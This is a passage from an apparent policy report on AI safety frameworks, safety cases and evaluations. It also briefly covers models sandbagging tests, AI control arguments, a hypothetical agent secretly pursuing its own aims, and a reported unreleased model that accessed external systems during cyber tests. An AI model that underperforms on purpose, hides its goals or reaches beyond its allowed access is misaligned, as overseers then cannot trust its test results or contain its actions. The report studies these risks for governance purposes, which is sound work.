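One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 records individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. So an Anthropic model helped judge Anthropic and its competitors, although Anthropic's rates are close to the average.

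No second person coded the changes independently, but two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. On whether a company had clearly announced a change, they agreed with the final codes about four times in five. Corrected for chance, that agreement is about 0.6, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want 0.8. Agreement on which changes were material, and on their direction, was above 0.9. Models from one family may share the same mistakes, so a human coder might have disagreed more.

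Zhu also designed the codebook and had a hypothesis to test, which is an obvious source of bias, but the later corrections mostly went against the hypothesis. A re-examination of 249 disputed records moved many changes from silent to partly announced. This cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more robust, although it counts a vague mention as no mention.

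Deciding whether a developer has disclosed a change can require judgement. Anthropic's older policy included a commitment to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, if the company could not secure them properly. Version 3.0 dropped it. In the first version of the study, Zhu gave this as an example of a change that Anthropic had not identified. The final coding counts it as announced, because Anthropic had explained in its post that it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. Both readings are reasonable, because readers of the post would have learned that Anthropic was giving up firm commitments, but not that this was one of them.

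The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a company announces its changes to a whole paragraph in one vague line, splitting that paragraph into three commitments produces three unclear changes instead of one. Zhu therefore repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

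Another limitation is that every change has the same weight. Anthropic explained at length the end of its unconditional promise to pause, the change most readers would have wanted to know about. Someone who read only the post would have been better informed than a strict rate of 67% suggests. On the other hand, leaving out xAI makes the industry look better. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise to 71%.

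The finding that 75% of changes were weakenings excludes new commitments, which makes it easy to misread. In the eight revisions with an account, companies weakened, removed or relocated 187 commitments, strengthened 54 and added 151. If every addition makes a framework stricter, the stricter changes slightly outnumber the looser ones. But counting can't show whether a new promise to publish a report makes up for an abandoned promise to pause. Zhu's rules also class a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, although without these mixed changes the share of weakenings is still 70%.

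The gap between weakenings and strengthenings needs a closer look too.

| Direction of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Companies left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings. But they were more likely to mention a weakening without making clear what it was than a strengthening, as DeepMind did with the word "sharpened". The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, though some of the numbers are small. OpenAI, for instance, strengthened only two commitments.

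By *Zhu*'s count, version 3.1 was the only one of DeepMind's two traced revisions that strengthened more commitments (ten) than it weakened (six). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a separate commentary, supports that coding by also judging the revision an improvement overall. Even in that version, DeepMind clearly announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

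### Vague announcements and depoliticisation

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is "structural secrecy", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her work on the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which specialisation prevents anyone in an organisation from seeing everything it is doing. The staff who write a changelog would then record the changes they knew about and miss others. That would explain why the accounts are patchy, but not why they are clearer about good news. Theories of decoupling, in which an organisation's public presentation drifts away from what it actually does, predict this bias, and Zhu thinks they fit the results better. But the study does not show that anyone meant to hide anything, and people who have spent months on a new safeguard may just be keener to write about it.

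The results matter most for Flinders and Buller's rule-based depoliticisation, because a binding rule restrains its author only if people notice when the author rewrites it. Otherwise a developer can present its framework as a fixed standard while remaining free to change it. Words like "sharpened" make this easier, because they make a decision about how much danger should trigger a response sound like routine maintenance.

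Failing to disclose a change is different from presenting it as technical, though. Comparing versions reveals a hidden value choice only when a commitment has changed and the evidence has not, and Zhu tracked the commitments but not the evidence. A company that quietly replaced an obsolete benchmark would raise its rate of undisclosed changes without concealing anything political. A company can also fully disclose a change and still present it as technical, as Anthropic did with its new weapons threshold.

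### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's transparency law for frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the duty covers.

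A justification explains why a framework changed but need not list the changes, and Zhu points out that the law does not define a material modification. The law forbids materially misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, but a vague account of a revision would probably not break that rule when the new text is public.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more than California does. A company that signs up must include a changelog with every update, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", along with a version number and date. It must also give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. Zhu argues that both regimes require a reason for the changes when they should require a list of them. This criticism is fair to California but less so to the Code, since a description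 of how a framework changed should cover the changes themselves. However, the Code doesn't specify how detailed that description must be, and it guarantees access only for the AI Office, not for the public.

Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. Its 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve months. The changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could see what the change concerned and why it was made, but not that the discussions might now be half as frequent. Both California and the EU Code require a yearly review, so Microsoft appears to have relaxed a voluntary promise to match the legal minimum.

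There is no sign yet that California's law has made accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions finished before the law took effect and 67% for the five finished afterwards. Because the revisions are few and come from different companies, this comparison cannot show the law's effect.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The study provides only weak evidence that lists as companies now write them are better than narratives. The strict rate was 61% for lists and 70% for narratives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Microsoft's account, the least complete, was also a list. The benefit would therefore have to come from requiring the list to be complete.

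A complete list of changes has drawbacks. Anthropic's list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries, and the end of the promise to pause might have attracted less attention there than it did in a narrative account. The developer would still decide which changes were material, and would have to label some of its own decisions as weakenings, which it might dispute. It might also write vaguer commitments from the start so that it had fewer weakenings to disclose later. Putting the most important changes first would solve the length problem, but the developer would still have an incentive to be vague.

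Anthropic has already released redlines for five of its eight revisions. A redline is a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked, so it is more complete than a list of changes. The recent ones are on Anthropic's policy page, next to each version. Zhu gives all five revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, because a redline shows every change to the text.

The objection to redlines is that they show every edit without indicating which ones matter. Zhu tested this on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marks fifteen passages. Six are editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine produce the five changes. Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three of the five. The redline showed the other two, but readers had to work out for themselves whether those changes made the policy looser or stricter.

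That was manageable with fifteen passages, but version 3.0 was a rewrite, and a redline would probably have crossed out most of the old policy. It is also the only revision since version 2.2 for which Anthropic did not publish a redline. Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty, but this conflicts with the requirement to state each change's direction. A developer could publish a list of changes with a redline, so that readers would know where to look and could check that the list was complete.

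### Objecting to a revision

Many of these revisions involve value choices. When a company decides how much faster AI research must become before it takes extra precautions, or how often a model may lie, it is partly deciding how much risk to accept. Companies usually publish the new text but often do not say that the choice has changed.

Sometimes even the old text is hard to find. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but one, in March 2025, narrowed Meta's framework. The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. The silent revision rate does not include such replacements. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has its own changelog, but the company has withdrawn the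 three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

Outsiders who spot a change can publicise it, but the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this is not enough, because the companies also write the standards others judge them by. Neither California's justification nor the EU's changelog gives the public a say before a revision takes effect, whereas HSE took comments before it revised its limits on nuclear risk.

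## Safety cases and the claim that a system is acceptably safe

A developer's safety framework covers all of its models, whereas a safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that this argument has to justify the framework too. The developer must show that a model stays below the capability thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release. The frameworks mostly omit that explanation.

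### From nuclear power to AI

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that a design was safe by following detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make a company examine the safety of its system as a whole. Under the safety case approach, a regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met that goal. Offshore oil and gas operators in Britain have had to do this since 1992, and the method has spread to railways, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

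Britain's Ministry of Defence published a definition in 2007 that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

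- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the safeguards prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. Under deference, people would rely on AI advisers to judge how likely a catastrophe is, but someone would still have to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

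### How writers build the argument

A safety case has a top claim, such as "this system poses no unacceptable risk", and a context, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds. For an AI model, the context includes who can use the model, how, and with which safeguards. The writers break the top claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly.

A safety case can support its main claim by decomposition, which splits the claim into parts. "No unacceptable risk" becomes "no unacceptable cyber risk", "no unacceptable biological risk" and so on. It can also use substitution, which replaces a claim that can't be tested with one that can. "The model cannot find flaws in a power station's software" might become "the model failed a set of practice exercises". Each method depends on a further claim, either that the list of parts is complete or that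 the exercises resemble the real task. A defeater is a reason why any part of this argument might fail, such as "unless the model was holding back" when a claim relies on the model failing a test.

The writers also need to define "unacceptable". Buhl and colleagues use the example of a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, over the period for which the system operates. If that period were a year, their example would permit a probability 10,000 times higher for a disaster of roughly similar size. Both figures are only illustrations, but either could go at the top of the same diagram with much the same steps below it.

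### A template for cyber risk

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through one example in detail. They were researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and they set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities even without safeguards. Developers were already relying largely on arguments of this kind, often without spelling them out. The template's argument runs as follows:

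1. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
2. Cyberattacks are either conventional or novel. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer undertakes to watch for them, to revise the safety case if they appear and to take the model offline in an emergency.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
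4. The AI model provides "uplift" if it lets this person perform as well as the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. Testers use capture-the-flag exercises as a substitute for real attacks. In these, the solver has to use hacking skills to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
6. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well people in each tier would score, which gives the pass mark.
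7. If the score with the model's help stays below the apprentice's mark, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide the uplift.

### Where value choices enter the template

The largest value choice is what counts as "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues note that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on the model's benefits, and they call setting it "a normative exercise beyond the scope of this paper". They assume that somebody else has already set the level and taken the benefits into account, so their safety case doesn't discuss benefits. This division of labour fits Jeffrey's view. But where no regulator has set a limit, the developer has to set one as well as argue that its system meets it.

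A full safety case would also need to claim that risks that are acceptable individually remain acceptable together. If a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in each of four areas, the total is close to 1 in 250. Whether that total is acceptable is a further value choice. Goemans and colleagues leave this claim out of their template and expect developers to rely on third parties, including government bodies, to support it.

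The template is also limited in scope because it measures how skilled an attacker becomes but not how many attacks they can make. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and 1% succeed. If a model lets them make 3,000 attacks of the same quality, the number of victims rises from 10 to 30, although no attacker has moved up a skill tier. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend research on it. Until someone fills it, a company could truthfully report no uplift from a model that had tripled the number of victims.

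Listing the threats takes expertise, but it also determines whose losses count. A developer that tested only for attacks on national infrastructure would learn little about fraud against pensioners. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that an AI model that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This may be wrong, because an expert may be able to correct and use flawed output that a novice could not. Goemans and colleagues also warn that governments keep some attack methods secret, so developers may need help from national cybersecurity authorities to complete the list.

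The developer must then decide how much proof is enough. Lowering the highest score a model can get and still pass protects the public better but will hold back more harmless models. Testers could keep improving their prompts and tools for months. Goemans and colleagues say they should ideally continue until no known technique promises a large improvement, at least when the threat involves sophisticated attackers. They also acknowledge that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model performs badly on.

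Their template treats each claim as true once the evidence supports it, although they suggest that developers could attach probabilities instead. Suppose an argument needs ten independent claims, and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. If a claim were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would not show that it is. Deciding whether 60% or 95% is enough requires the value judgment Rudner described, about how serious a mistake would be.

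Some claims in the template have no supporting evidence. For instance, Goemans and colleagues assume that they have identified every important reason why testers might underestimate a model. They label these claims as assumptions and describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so it could hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards or the model's behaviour keep the risk low enough. That argument would need quite different evidence, but someone would still have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

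### The case for the method

Buhl and colleagues give two main reasons for using safety cases. The first is that writing out the whole safety argument helps developers and outside reviewers find weaknesses in a risk assessment that a list of test results would not reveal. The second is that the method is flexible, because a developer can choose the tests and safeguards that suit a particular system. If a regulator prescribed today's tests instead, they would soon be out of date.

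Methods for making safety cases for frontier AI are at an early stage, and nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous systems are safe. Developers and regulators also lack the staff and procedures to review safety cases properly. Even in older industries, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because serious accidents are too rare for easy comparison. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners are also the ones who write and review them.

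Clymer and colleagues are similarly cautious about the arguments themselves. They rate possible arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could provide and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and no argument gets the top rating on all three. They also recommend lower probability limits for worse catastrophes, and continuous monitoring by auditors, who could revoke a certification if new evidence undermined the case for it.

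### Paper safety and confirmation bias

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official Nimrod Review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety", because the document only confirms a conclusion already reached.

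Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a similar worry about AI companies. He expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would distort their thinking, especially since the company would very likely go ahead even if they failed to make the case, and would want the document to make the company look good. He would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, with comments from outside experts who have no conflict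 of interest. The report would not need to state a level of risk.

The natural reply, which Greenblatt himself discusses, is about the burden of proof. When evidence is sparse, "the company cannot show that its model is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, while "there is no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like a reason to continue. A company can also avoid looking for evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

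Anthropic's experience gives some support to each side. The company disclosed embarrassing facts in its Risk Reports, such as weapons filters that had not been running. But it also used the reports to argue for a conclusion, and in February it described a staff survey more reassuringly than the answers justified. Anthropic still had an incentive to reach a comfortable answer, even with a different type of document.

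Clymer and colleagues suggest another safeguard: reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, which puts the AI system "on trial". Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their rejection as a replacement is only a weak reason not to use the two together, which would give someone the job of looking for what the developer had missed. Whoever prepares the risk case would need similar access to the model and funding from someone other than the developer.

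### What AI developers left out of the method

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, have a more basic objection. They argue that researchers working on AI safety cases have borrowed the method's name, diagrams and reputation but left out much of what made it useful.

Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, remove the hazards they can, reduce the rest and record what remains. The safety case then explains and justifies this work. AI researchers have more often started with a short list of catastrophes and asked whether a model could cause them. Feakins and colleagues question this approach using the example of a model that pursues the wrong goal, a well-established hazard. They ask whether it counts only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage,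 or kill a certain number of people, and "If so, who decides?"

The missing work also includes decisions developers make before they have a finished model to test. A company might remove material about weapons from the training data, or reject a design because nobody could follow the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI safety case that relies on tests at the end does not show whether the early decisions were good or bad.

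They also find a fault in the construction of the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. The missing step matters because it would have to explain why the developer could withdraw the model before serious harm occurred. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that the developer could not do so in time as a defeater, but do not resolve it.

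The criticism is a little harsh on some of its targets. Goemans and colleagues offered a template for only one part of a safety case, and stated that assurance before release decisions also matters. Buhl and colleagues note that in some industries work on the safety case starts before the system exists. If a model cannot do something dangerous, its developer has less need to explain how it was built. But the criticism becomes stronger as inability arguments fail, because a developer then has to show that a capable model will behave well, and tests at the end of development are weaker evidence of that.

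Feakins and colleagues also observe that the argument for using safety cases in AI depends on their use in hazardous industries. If AI developers do not adopt those industries' techniques, the comparison with nuclear power gives no reason for confidence. Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar complaint about borrowed vocabulary, but Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic that developers can learn the techniques.

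Better hazard analysis would not settle the value choices, as one of the paper's own examples shows. To stop a model from helping with weapons, a developer trains it on human feedback and then adds further safeguards. This training can also make the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Feakins and colleagues write that the "risk owner" may choose to accept this. If the risk owner is the developer, it is accepting a harm to its users. Feakins and colleagues also say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, but they do not explain what should happen if these groups disagree.

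### Does an explicit argument invite challenge?

An explicit argument lets critics challenge specific steps. Someone who doubts that capture-the-flag exercises resemble real break-ins can point to the step that assumes they do, and the developer then has to answer or leave the objection visibly unanswered. METR found the weakness in Anthropic's survey in much the same way.

Objections to the acceptable level of risk are harder to fit into a safety case. In the cyber template, the claims below the top one concern whether the risk is under the limit, not where the limit should be. A critic who thinks the limit is too high could accept all the evidence and find no step to dispute. A large diagram with evidence under every branch may also make the top claim look proven, even though it partly depends on someone's choice of limit.

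A safety case makes factual steps easier to challenge, but it may make value choices look settled unless the writers include them in the argument. They could add a claim about who set the limit on acceptable risk, for what reasons and with whose agreement. Reviewers could then ask for evidence of that agreement, as they would for a test result. Two proposals from 2026 partly address this problem, one by recording challenges and the other by asking decision-makers to justify the question they set out to answer.

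### Defeater Cards

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers often document challenges to safety cases so badly that later reviewers cannot tell who raised a problem or why someone dismissed it. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records and turned these into a standard card for recording the what, why, who, when, where and how of each challenge.

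Their main example is a card for a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The table contains a shortened version of that card and an invented one for the gap in the cyber template.

| Field | Drone card | Invented cyber card |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | Sensors disagree, so the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it | The model lets attackers make more attacks without making them more skilled |
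| Why does it matter? | The safety case assumes that combining sensors improves reliability | The safety case measures only skill |
| Who assessed it? | Specialists in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation | A fraud investigator |
| When does it happen? | In glare or partial cloud | After release, as more people use the model |
| Where does it apply? | The collision-avoidance system, on daytime flights | Attacks on small businesses |
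| How will the team respond? | Stop the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun | Monitor the number of attacks and restrict automated accounts |
| What risk remains? | The drone may still miss another aircraft | Victims may lose money before anyone notices |

The drone card shows how the format can help a reviewer. It lists the problem as still open. Blocked views and cluttered radar are among the causes it gives, but the remedy it lists deals only with the sun and is not available on every aircraft. Someone who saw only the word "mitigated" in a diagram would not know to ask about either limitation.

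Gohar and colleagues also want teams to record their reasons for rejecting a challenge, because an auditor can learn as much from a rejected argument as from an accepted one. This would be particularly useful for value choices. If a company dismissed the invented cyber card because small businesses could afford the losses, it would have to record that reason.

The card records the professional backgrounds of the people who assessed the problem but not their names, to protect their privacy. The backgrounds help a reviewer judge whether the team lacked some kind of expertise. Listing them could also make a challenge look weak if it came from someone whose only qualification was being exposed to the risk. The card has no separate field for who accepted the remaining risk, although a team could put this in the comments.

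Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor problems and omits the serious ones to make its case look robust. They suggest outside assessment and formal tests of completeness to prevent this. They have not studied how people use the cards in practice, and their two case studies concern the drone and a molecular device made from DNA, so the value of the cards for frontier AI is still unproven. The format does not require a company to publish the cards or to accept a challenge from outside.

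### The Understanding Basis

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now a company can have AI write a coherent document that no one there has properly understood, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time for scrutiny.

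Barrett and colleagues ask for an Understanding Basis, a structured account of why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It covers whether the safety argument is coherent, whether evidence supports it, whether its simplifications are "true enough" and whether it agrees with other sources. Sorting attackers into ascending tiers of skill, as the cyber template does, is a simplification that would need this kind of defence. Reviewers should also look for what they call pathological coherence, in which an argument seems consistent only because its authors have left out awkward facts or glossed over dissent.

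The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims, with supporting evidence, that their understanding is sufficient. It covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the choice of how to frame that decision. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict what would change under different conditions, challenge it and say how it might need revising. Tests could include defending the safety case without automated help or spotting the flaw in plausible AI-written text.

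Decision-makers can rely on someone else's knowledge if they explain why that is justified. They must also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it. For example, an executive might not know how a test works but need only its result. If the decision depends on an assumption that the executive only partly understands, they must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else or decline to decide.

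The requirement to justify the framing is the most relevant to value choices. It is part of the personal statement and a separate document called the Decision Basis, not the Understanding Basis. Barrett and colleagues treat it as a gate because someone might understand the other three subjects perfectly and still answer the wrong question. A company that asks "is this model safe enough to release next month?" has already left out releasing it to fewer people, waiting a year or asking those exposed to the risk. Under this method, the decision-maker would have to describe such alternatives, explain why they chose their question and say what evidence would change that choice. They should also be able to explain that choice to the people who bear the consequences.

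Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. They report that the method was workable and led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went along. But they worked through the roles themselves and have not yet tried the tests of understanding they devised on decision-makers.

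The method could expose an executive who approves a release without understanding it. It is less useful against one who knows that a release endangers bystanders and approves it anyway. Explaining the framing to those bystanders would inform them but would not let them reject it.

### Who judges the case

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. In some settings, a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator or an industry committee could assess the case. An industry committee would know the technology well, but its members would share the developer's interest in a lenient standard.

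The same question arises before release, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent the model from accessing those systems.

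A requirement to make a safety case before training continues would fill a gap and answer part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism. It would be hard to meet, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to argue from earlier versions and from the strength of its controls. The requirement's effect would depend on who judged the argument. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume the paused run, and resumed it on 28 August. If a company also judged its own safety case, it would have to put its reasoning in writing, but nobody else could refuse permission. An outside judge could refuse, but the public would probably see little of the evidence, because much of it would concern unreleased models and security weaknesses.

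The claim that a system is acceptably safe always includes a value choice. Goemans and colleagues state this explicitly, but a company that fills in their template does not have to. Outsiders can challenge the choice effectively only if someone independent of the developer must consider their objections and can reject the case. A regulator can have that power in older industries, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its argument is good enough.

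Even business customers often do not have a safety case to examine for the AI models they buy. Barrett and colleagues found that a company like their fictional robot maker would benefit from having one, which it could incorporate into its own safety case. For their trial, they could use material that Google DeepMind had published, but they report that frontier developers do not currently make such safety cases available to customers.

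## Evaluations treated as standards in United States policy

A safety case for an AI model usually depends on evaluations that the developer chose or wrote. Fire doors, by contrast, are tested to a published standard that specifies how a laboratory must heat the door and how long the door must hold, and people other than the manufacturer helped decide both. American officials and companies often talk about AI evaluations as if they had the same standing as the fire door test.

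### What gives a standard its authority

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, defines a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process". Subject experts develop it, and a recognised professional organisation typically approves it. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) builds its argument on this definition and points out that most standards are voluntary, so a standard has force only if people who did not write it accept it.

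People accept a standard partly for its technical content and partly because of how experts agreed on it. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting rules, requires a balance of interests and has policies for handling opposing views. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules of the internet, requires only "rough consensus".

A company can write a technical evaluation without anyone outside the company agreeing to its tasks or pass mark. A rival can publish a different test, and a developer can cite whichever one makes its model look best. The people who write an evaluation may also lack expertise in the subject it tests. GPT-4's passing score on the American bar exam made headlines, but passing the exam is different from practising law, and lawyers know better than AI researchers what the exam leaves out.

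In other fields, an evaluation checks a product against a standard that people have already agreed on. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations come first and then take the place of the missing standard. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 97% of requests for instructions on self-harm. If users make a million such requests, the model answers 30,000. A standard would have to set a limit on how many answers are acceptable, and doctors and bereaved families could argue about that limit before anyone adopted it. The 97% score doesn't include a limit, but readers may still take it for a pass.

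### The standards metaphor

Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor". In their view, it makes evaluations seem neutral, expert and equally valid for everyone, although evaluators have not followed the procedures that justify such trust in a standard. Authority then moves from regulators to evaluations, and from specialists in consumer protection, civil rights or privacy to the people who build AI.

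One of their examples is a web page where OpenAI describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child protection, bias and elections. If people accept that a company understands bias because it wrote a test for bias, the company becomes an authority on discrimination without persuading anyone who works on the subject.

Officials have also encouraged the impression that evaluations are standards. When the US AI Safety Institute agreed to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST said the institute was building on NIST's "more than 120-year legacy" in measurement and standards. But NIST also described the work as exploratory research, which is far from a standard. The Commerce Department has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although evaluations remain central to its work.

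In a submission to the White House for the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that writes reasoning tests for AI, Wagner (2025) wrote that benchmarks (tests for comparing models) "influence global standards that shape the competitive landscape". She asked for American leadership on AI standards, a federal benchmarking hub and more independent testing organisations. After the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, the ARC Prize Foundation (2025) said the plan included all three requests. The foundation called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers" and warned that a Chinese-led system could disadvantage American companies.

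This example shows how easily people move from "benchmark" to "standard". It is weaker evidence that anyone hides the politics, because the foundation stated its political purpose openly. The foundation is also not an AI developer, and its proposals would give authority to independent testers, including itself. It is hard to tell how much the foundation influenced the plan, because it says it wrote its proposals to fit the country's strategic priorities, so some overlap would be likely anyway.

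### Frame analysis and Amodei's testimony

Abdu and Jacobs examine what the wording of policy documents makes seem natural. Yew and Judge (2025) do something similar in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, using the political scientist Robert Entman's definition of framing as highlighting some facets of an issue and connecting them "so as to promote a particular interpretation, evaluation, and/or solution". An analyst can study a document's frame by asking what its author presents as the problem, whom the author treats as an expert, which remedies follow and what the author leaves out.

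The method depends heavily on which words the analyst picks. Abdu and Jacobs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with testing for cars and aeroplanes. He therefore wanted funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs conclude that he was arguing for delaying regulation and for putting technical expertise, particularly the industry's, at the centre of governance.

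In the full text, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), however, Amodei was open to delay. Just before the quoted passage, he suggested that legislation could make safety tests mandatory for all models and require models to pass them before deployment. He added that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which might be necessary. In the part that Abdu and Jacobs cut from the middle of the quotation, he proposed NIST as the overseer and public funding for research that was not "tied to a corporation". BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported at the time that he had urged Congress to legislate.

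| Question | The passage as quoted | The whole testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The science of testing AI is immature | AI may soon help people carry out biological attacks, and the science of testing is immature |
| Who are the experts? | Researchers who work on measurement | Also biosecurity specialists, government agencies and independent testers |
| What should happen? | Fund that research | Also make models pass tests before release and keep AI technology away from bad actors |
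| What does the author leave out? | Any requirement to pass the tests | Who decides what counts as a pass |

Part of Abdu and Jacobs's argument still holds. Amodei treated testing as the main way to govern AI, and he did not explain how anyone would choose the pass mark or whether the people at risk would have a say. But a reader who saw only the quotation would think he wanted research instead of regulation, when he had asked for both.

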